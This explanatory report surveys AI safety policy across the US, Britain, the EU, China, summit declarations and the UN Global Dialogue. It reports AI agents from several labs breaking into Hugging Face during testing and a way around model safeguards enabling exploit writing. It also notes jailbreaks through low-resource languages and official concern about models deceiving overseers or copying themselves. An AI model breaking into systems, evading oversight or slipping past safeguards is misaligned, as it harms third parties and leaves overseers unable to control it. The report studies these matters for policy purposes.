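Ten days after the administration signed the order on voluntary cooperation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards. Without those safeguards, the models could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

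The letter covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, but not American citizens. That is an odd way to define the danger, since an American criminal could do as much damage with the same model. The letter was probably limited to foreigners because Lutnick used export-control law, which is about keeping technology from them. The order affected Americans too, because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice and disabled both models for everyone.

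Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, though the letter applied equally to Canadians. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it didn't have that power yet. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes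 wider concern among developers and their customers about the government's willingness to intervene.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and four days later the department withdrew the whole directive (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that the government had not published the original letter. The public could therefore learn only second-hand how the government defined the risk behind one of its most forceful actions on AI risk.

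### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace these improvised measures with a law. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
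| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act covers the widest range of problems. It would let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could seek damages from the developer even if nobody at the company intended the break-in.

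Hashim and colleagues, who clearly want strong regulation, see the long delay as the draft's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The draft is also the only one of the three with support from both parties, though only one Republican supports it.

CAISI's position is not secure either, because it exists by a Commerce Department decision. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

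### What the British institute dropped

When the British government renamed its institute and dropped bias from the remit in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", ORF Middle East reports. His wording makes bias sound like a matter of opinion, which is only partly fair. People disagree about which differences in treatment are unjust, but testers can measure whether a chatbot's advice changes with the user's name.

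The rest of the institute's remit stayed much the same or grew. In its announcement, the government mentioned chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it created a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute also kept working on AI systems that act on their own and on AI's influence over people's opinions. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that began with about £15 million.

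ORF Middle East puts Britain in the "pro-security" camp, using "security" in its technical sense. Britain's spending on alignment research doesn't fit that sense, which classes such research as safety work, so the new name exaggerates the change.

The institute is a research body inside a government department and does not license AI models. It can report that a model is dangerous, but it relies on ministers or the company to act on its findings.

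### Products, rights and systemic risk in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI much as EU law regulates lifts, toys and medical devices. A company has to show that a risky product meets requirements before selling it. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it covers both a faulty robot and a discriminatory hiring tool.

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" ones, which include hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients by urgency. These rules apply regardless of how advanced the model is. If a bank uses a model to help decide who gets a loan, the model's supplier has to check its data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. A rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain what part the AI played.

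The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This exception depends on who uses the AI, not on who is in danger, so it does not exempt the maker of a commercial chatbot that could help a terrorist build a weapon.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could seriously affect public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

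The EU's voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lists four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. This list is quite similar to the American and British ones. The EU's rules for everyday uses of AI are closer to the agenda of AI ethics researchers, so the EU covers both the narrow and broad meanings of AI safety, with different rules for each.

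ORF Middle East reports that some ethicists who worked on the guidelines for the Act have called it "ethics-washing", meant to calm the public and speed up the adoption of AI. The Act's timetable gives critics another reason for doubt. Its bans have applied since February 2025, but most of the duties for high-risk systems, including those on the supplier of the bank's loan model, don't apply yet.

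### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator has to choose one or use both. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge about AI *anquan*, translated in the official English version as "AI safety and security".

A Chinese official who says AI must be *anquan* might mean it should work reliably, resist hackers or pose no threat to Communist Party rule. The best way to tell which is to look at what the government asks companies to do.

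The clearest instructions are in a standard that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, developers filter their training data and test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which they update at least once a month. The questions must cover 31 risks, and the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A company can't legally launch a public chatbot in China until it has filed the model with the regulator and met its standards.

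One of the bodies behind the Chinese standard helped to write sample questions that class advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of terrorism and extremism. But political content is only part of the standard. Of its 31 risks, eight come under core socialist values, nine are types of discrimination, and others concern privacy, trade secrets and inaccurate answers. Both China and the EU would count it as a safety problem if a chatbot treated patients differently because of their ethnicity.

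A national standards committee issued China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It has a wider scope than the filing rules but, unlike them, is only guidance. It separates risks within the technology, such as opaque algorithms and poor data, from risks in its use, such as cyberattacks and help with making weapons. It also raises the possibility that AI will one day escape human control. The September 2025 revision made preventing loss of control a guiding principle and put more emphasis on social effects, including job losses and emotional dependence on chatbots.

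China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, announced in Shanghai in July 2025, is aimed at other countries. It combines safety with access to AI, common standards and a larger role for the UN.

### Whether China shares Western concerns

In February 2025, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the association using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. CnAISDA is a network of existing universities and research centres. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", reversing the order in the English name.

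Singer and colleagues find that the association mainly represents China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, does not seem set up to test models itself. Its exact relationship to the government is unclear. Several of its members do run tests, including some that check for answers that might damage China's image and others that check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals.

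Singer and colleagues think that many of the experts involved are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks and may be influencing China's leaders. Others see more convergence between Chinese and Western views. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us".

The China Media Project disagrees, pointing out that ten of the 17 companies that signed the 2024 pledge also contributed to the standard on core socialist values, so they probably understood *anquan* in the pledge in a similar way. When its researchers asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two named none and praised the government's efforts. The third suggested some but also promoted government initiatives. The researchers argue that the political control China treats as part of AI safety is itself dangerous, because it helps an authoritarian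 state shape public opinion.

The chatbot test was tiny, but the written rules also show that political control is central to what China enforces. Chinese scientists may still be sincere in their concern about loss of control, since a company can follow a censorship rule and also worry about losing control of its models.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. The China Media Project supports talks with China about catastrophic risks, and Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backs the association largely because it wants a role in global discussions. They disagree partly about which sense of *anquan* matters most, which depends on who is asking. A diplomat negotiating over AI-designed viruses can work with the concerns the two countries share, while a school choosing a Chinese chatbot for history lessons has more reason to care about the censorship.

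### Comparing American and Chinese documents

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for shared concerns more systematically. In April 2024, they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including regulations, technical standards and company reports. They read each one in its original language and marked every passage about one of eight risks or a way of governing AI. For example, a rule that makes a video app explain how it chooses videos would count under transparency.

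This produced 430 quotations. Two of the researchers then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each subject, and the team discussed any differences between the ratings. "Strong" overlap meant that most of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of it diverged.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
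| Strong | Lack of transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, bringing different groups together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness, bias, unexplainable decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | External audits, licensing or registration, watermarks, evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, limits on data or computing power, liability, pilot schemes |

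China and the United States agreed most on the least controversial subjects, such as reliability, which hardly any government would oppose. Agreement on dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, would be more useful, but the two countries differed on the details. One Chinese evaluation put hazardous chemicals in the same group of forbidden content as gambling and pornography. American officials were more concerned with how much an AI system would add to what an attacker could already find online. A Chinese tester might therefore check whether a chatbot refuses to discuss a poison, while an American tester might check whether its answers make a poisoning more likely to succeed.

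The comparison is also uneven. Based on figures from Siddiqui and colleagues, 85% of the American quotations came from the executive branch, compared with 34% of the Chinese ones, even with Communist Party documents included. Nearly half of the Chinese quotations came from companies. Some of the overlap is therefore between American officials and Chinese businesses, which may have been copying American practice. Tencent, for example, cited American model evaluations in one of its reports.

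Also, none of the eight risk categories covered politically sensitive content. Siddiqui and colleagues mention that Chinese evaluations concentrate on it, but their table could not show this as a difference. The omission helps explain why their results look so much more encouraging than the China Media Project's. Their aim was to find subjects for talks, and it was reasonable to concentrate on common ground for that purpose.

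The American half of the comparison is now out of date because it relied heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge. That order was an important source of American concern about bias, so the overlap on bias has probably shrunk. In 2024, loss of control was a much more common subject in the United States than in China, but China's revised framework now features it prominently, so the overlap on that subject may have grown.

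### Official priorities after the 2026 break-ins

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. If these events changed official priorities, later government texts should include a risk that earlier ones left out.

In the United States, CAISI's 2025 instructions mentioned covert malicious behaviour only in adversaries' AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed an accord saying that the companies should monitor their own models' alignment and make sure that the models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects this wording to earlier incidents. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam had already asked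 in August for the act to include rules on containing models, because of the Hugging Face break-in.

Other changes are harder to attribute to the incidents. A draft bill from two members of Congress in early June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws. But the Democrats won control of Congress between June and December, which could explain the change just as well. The government's interest in AI hacking also began before the break-ins, since the order to Anthropic dates from June.

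The incidents have had less effect on who makes the decisions. The September accord calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of board members. It has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

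Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with the companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The name follows an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on the day of the accord. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for AI that far surpasses people, so the official term also covers systems they would not call superintelligent.

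The Director of National Intelligence chairs the force, which suggests that the government still sees AI safety mainly as a security matter. In early December, the six companies agreed to hire auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

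The other three jurisdictions are less useful for this test because their official texts already included loss of control before the break-ins. Britain did so in 2023, and the EU's code of practice and China's revised framework followed in 2025, so the American change looks partly like catching up.

A regulator may list a risk and still be unable to act on it in time. The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and China's rules for chatbots apply to services for the public. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. Two American measures would apply at that earlier stage. The government's unpublished framework, which is voluntary, would reportedly limit how a company's own staff can use a model under review. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would have government evaluators test models before companies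 use them internally.

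## Summit declarations and the safety priorities of India and other developing countries

Governments held four large summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026, at Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Each produced a non-binding declaration. The declarations still matter because they record which dangers a large and varied group of governments agreed to name.

### Four declarations

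The organisers called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit, the second the AI Seoul Summit, the third the AI Action Summit, and the fourth the AI Impact Summit.

| Summit | What the text says about risk | Who signed | Notable names missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation, with a mention of bias and privacy | 28 countries and the EU | Most of Africa and Latin America |
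| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Chemical and biological weapons, and AI that evades human oversight | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley |
| Paris, February 2025 | A pledge of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | The United States and the United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A general paragraph on "secure and trusted AI" | 91 countries and organisations | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had signed at Bletchley and Seoul |

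In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, so development was part of the summit series from the start.

Fewer countries took part in the talks on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a separate session at Bletchley with leading AI companies, ten countries and the EU. None of the ten was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. In Seoul six months later, the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared tests and data. India and Kenya had helped to name the dangers but were not in the group with the most detailed plans for measuring them.

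The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the Seoul texts, which are the most specific of the series. Ministers said a model could be severely dangerous if it could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which the risk would be severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also said that testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity.

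The UK and the US, which had led the earlier work on testing, refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, quotes a British spokesperson's complaint that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on national security. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." The US declined to give its reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS reports that US officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a report in the Times that the US had also wanted no mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations.

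Both countries signed in New Delhi a year later. The version that the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", but contains "voluntary" ten times. It supports security in AI systems, voluntary measures by industry and a shared collection of testing tools, but gives no example of what might go wrong.

Britain's decision to sign is a little odd, because it had refused the Paris statement for saying too little about national security, and this declaration doesn't mention the subject. Perhaps the declaration promised so little that signing it seemed harmless.

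IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the total on 24 February, after a few late additions. The declaration does not explain why any country is missing. South Africa, Argentina and Colombia are also absent from the embassy's list, but that is not evidence that they objected to the text, since a government may not have sent anyone or replied in time.

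### Whether more than the names changed

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, doubted in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that the summits' new names were "much more than cosmetic". He was criticizing what he saw as a continuing atmosphere of fear at international meetings on AI.

The declarations changed much more than he acknowledged. In Seoul, ministers wrote about models that deceive their overseers, while in New Delhi, governments agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The New Delhi text also omits the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose before the Paris summit.

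The move towards impact added fewer new subjects than the summits' names suggest, and its main effect was to remove the old ones. The Bletchley declaration already calls fairness, bias and privacy "critically important", and it never uses the word "existential". *For People, Planet, and Progress*, by Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, describes Bletchley as a conversation about existential risk that broadened into one about AI's real-world impact, which is a fair account of how people remember the summit, though not of the declaration's text.

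Technical safety work continued outside the declarations. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi and that the network of government testing institutes still meets. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. Researchers who test models for governments may therefore have noticed little difference between the summits.

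The loss was mainly political, because after Seoul a campaigner could hold a company to a description of severe risk that 27 countries had signed. The New Delhi declaration attracted over three times as many signatures but gave campaigners nothing comparable to cite. That omission probably helped it attract signatures, since few governments have a reason to refuse a text that names no danger. Brookings sees the US signature as a possible sign that the country will accept voluntary cooperation, though Kratsios told the summit that the US would "totally reject global governance of AI".

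### What developing countries want to count

Kratsios also argued that a focus on safety "isolates developing countries" from the AI economy. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, took a different view in a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. He wrote that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to whether institutions are ready. He asked for fair access to data and computing power as an addition to the frontier agenda, and he praised tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises particular precautions if a model reaches a particular level of ability.

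Researchers have given the most detailed statements of what those additions might be. Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is the transcript of a discussion from the same month as the Paris summit, with one speaker for each of five regions. The speakers represented themselves, not their governments.

Several of them raised concerns about local languages. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies said that Creole and Indigenous languages are largely missing from training data, so AI systems misrepresent Caribbean cultures. Jam Kraprayoon, who covered Southeast Asia, was more concerned that people can get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language with little training data. That weakness endangers everyone, since a criminal who speaks only English can have a request translated into such a language.

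A second concern was dependence on foreign systems. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, speaking about Africa, pointed out that companies in rich countries decide alone which parts of a model to release and to whom, and that their governments increasingly want to withhold advanced models on national security grounds. Sixteen months later, the American order that led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide showed that this concern was realistic. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered other countries American-built data centres under their own control, telling them, "They build it; it's yours." Controlling a data centre would protect a country that runs a downloaded model there, but not one that pays for access to a model on someone else's machines.

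Many countries also lack the means to test the AI systems they import. Tewari and Hickok report from a meeting in Delhi that whole regions are short of language data, evaluation standards and hardware, and that some Pacific states have no data protection law. Maia Levy Daniel told the Brookings discussion that most AI bills in Latin America require some kind of risk evaluation without saying how to do one. Brazil's bill, she said, does set out a detailed method, after three years of consultation. She added that the region has no settled definition of AI safety and that the term has no perfect Spanish translation. The usual word, *seguridad*, also means security, as does the Chinese *anquan*.

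The last demand is for a share of AI's benefits. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. It warns that developing countries could come to depend on foreign products trained on their own national data.

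The speakers in the Brookings discussion disagreed about frontier AI. Kraprayoon's main example was the scam centres of Myanmar and Cambodia, where hundreds of thousands of people already work and more capable AI could make fraud and hacking much easier. Chege defined safety as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including present harms that could grow. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke for Oceania, said the AI safety movement had failed because it chased undefined futures while data centres used up water and electricity that Pacific communities need now.

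Governments also differ over methods. A participant in the Delhi meeting described India's approach as building safety into a system's design instead of checking for compliance afterwards. Brazil's bill relies more on legal duties, such as documentation and impact assessments. The two approaches are compatible, but a developer could follow India's without producing any evidence that an outsider could inspect.

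### Development policy or safety

One objection is that much of this is development policy rather than AI safety. Reliable electricity, data centres and training courses are worth having, but finance and energy ministries already deal with them, and a safety institute has limited staff. Ramlal's list of Caribbean concerns included power cuts and natural disasters, which make AI hard to use but are not failures of AI. Similarly, people are right to be angry when a poor country runs short of a medicine, but they don't usually call the shortage a drug safety problem.

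The comparison with medicines also supports a reply. Testing a drug only on adults does not show that it is safe for children, however good the results. Likewise, a chatbot has not been shown to be safe for a population if nobody has tested it in that population's language.

An overall score can easily hide a chatbot's failures in less-used languages. Suppose testers send it 10,000 dangerous requests, 9,500 in English and 500 in less-used languages. It complies with 1% of the English requests (95) and 40% of the others (200), for a total of 295 failures. The developer can then truthfully announce that the model refuses 97% of dangerous requests.

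Those numbers are invented, but the UN panel found a gap of this kind. Kraprayoon gave no failure rates. The size of the gap presumably varies a lot between languages and models, which is a reason to publish results for each language separately.

If a model refuses all of 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests, a tester can be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 1% of similar ones. Doing this in 22 languages, the number that India's digital public services aim to cover, would take 6,600 requests for each type of danger, which a computer could send in an afternoon. The harder task is finding people who can write realistic requests in each language and judge the answers. Translating an English list would miss slang and local methods of fraud, which is why Kraprayoon wants regional experts to help design the tests.

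This reply applies to failures in local languages and the lack of capacity to test, but only partly to dependence. A hospital that relies on a foreign model has a safety interest in not losing it overnight. Exclusion from benefits, as when a hospital has never had such a model, is better described as a matter of development or justice, though it is no less important.

The boundary between safety and development is less clear in practice, because testing a model also takes computing power. In a United Nations transcript of a session in Geneva, a speaker says that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over "which risks are measured" and which languages are evaluated. Someone who thinks safety means only preventing catastrophes could accept that argument and support paying for test facilities in Nairobi or Dhaka, while leaving the rest of the development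 budget to others.

The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention languages, which is surprising given how often they came up and that the Seoul ministers had mentioned them. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that frontier developers and Indian firms such as Sarvam separately made a voluntary commitment to "multilingual and contextual evaluations". Vaishnaw said this put India at the forefront of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance".

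### The first Global Dialogue

The UN resolution that set up the scientific panel also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. At the summits, the hosts had chosen which governments to invite. In ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres says the Dialogue gives every country "a seat at the table". The speaker in the UN transcript said that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had no meaningful part in the main international discussions.

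Attendance was certainly broad. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

The meeting settled very little beyond that. Its main product is a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who observed four areas of "emerging convergence". As UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out, these are:

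- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not just access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work on it together.

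Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that Guterres had opened the meeting with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. The co-chairs' four areas include human rights and capacity but not safety or transparency, and none of them concerns weapons, loss of control or the testing of models. Five months before the Dialogue met, Kratsios had named it as an example of a forum ruled by fear, but that describes this outcome poorly.

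Even the convergence on human rights seems overstated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. Uruguay delivered that statement, G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), but in its own statement it called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

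A bloc's statement usually contains only what all its members will accept, so the omission doesn't mean that each of them opposes human rights. But it does suggest that the members who wanted to include the subject either could not get agreement or did not press hard. The division is not simply between rich and poor countries, since the EU and Australia referred to human rights law, while Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights.

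This disagreement affects what counts as a safety problem. If a government buys a system to monitor an ethnic minority and it works as intended, countries that put human rights first will see a serious harm, while those that put access and capacity first may consider the purchase a success.

Campaigners in developing countries do not always side with their governments' bloc either. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* quotes a joint statement to the Dialogue in which groups complain that "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations" dominate AI. Replacing an American supplier with a Chinese one would not end the dependence that worries these groups.

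According to EJIL: Talk!, the Dialogue could most plausibly produce commitments on universal access to AI and the ability to govern it. Its next session is in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland will host the next summit in the older series in Geneva the same year. Developing countries may soon have a third place to take their demands, because China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026).
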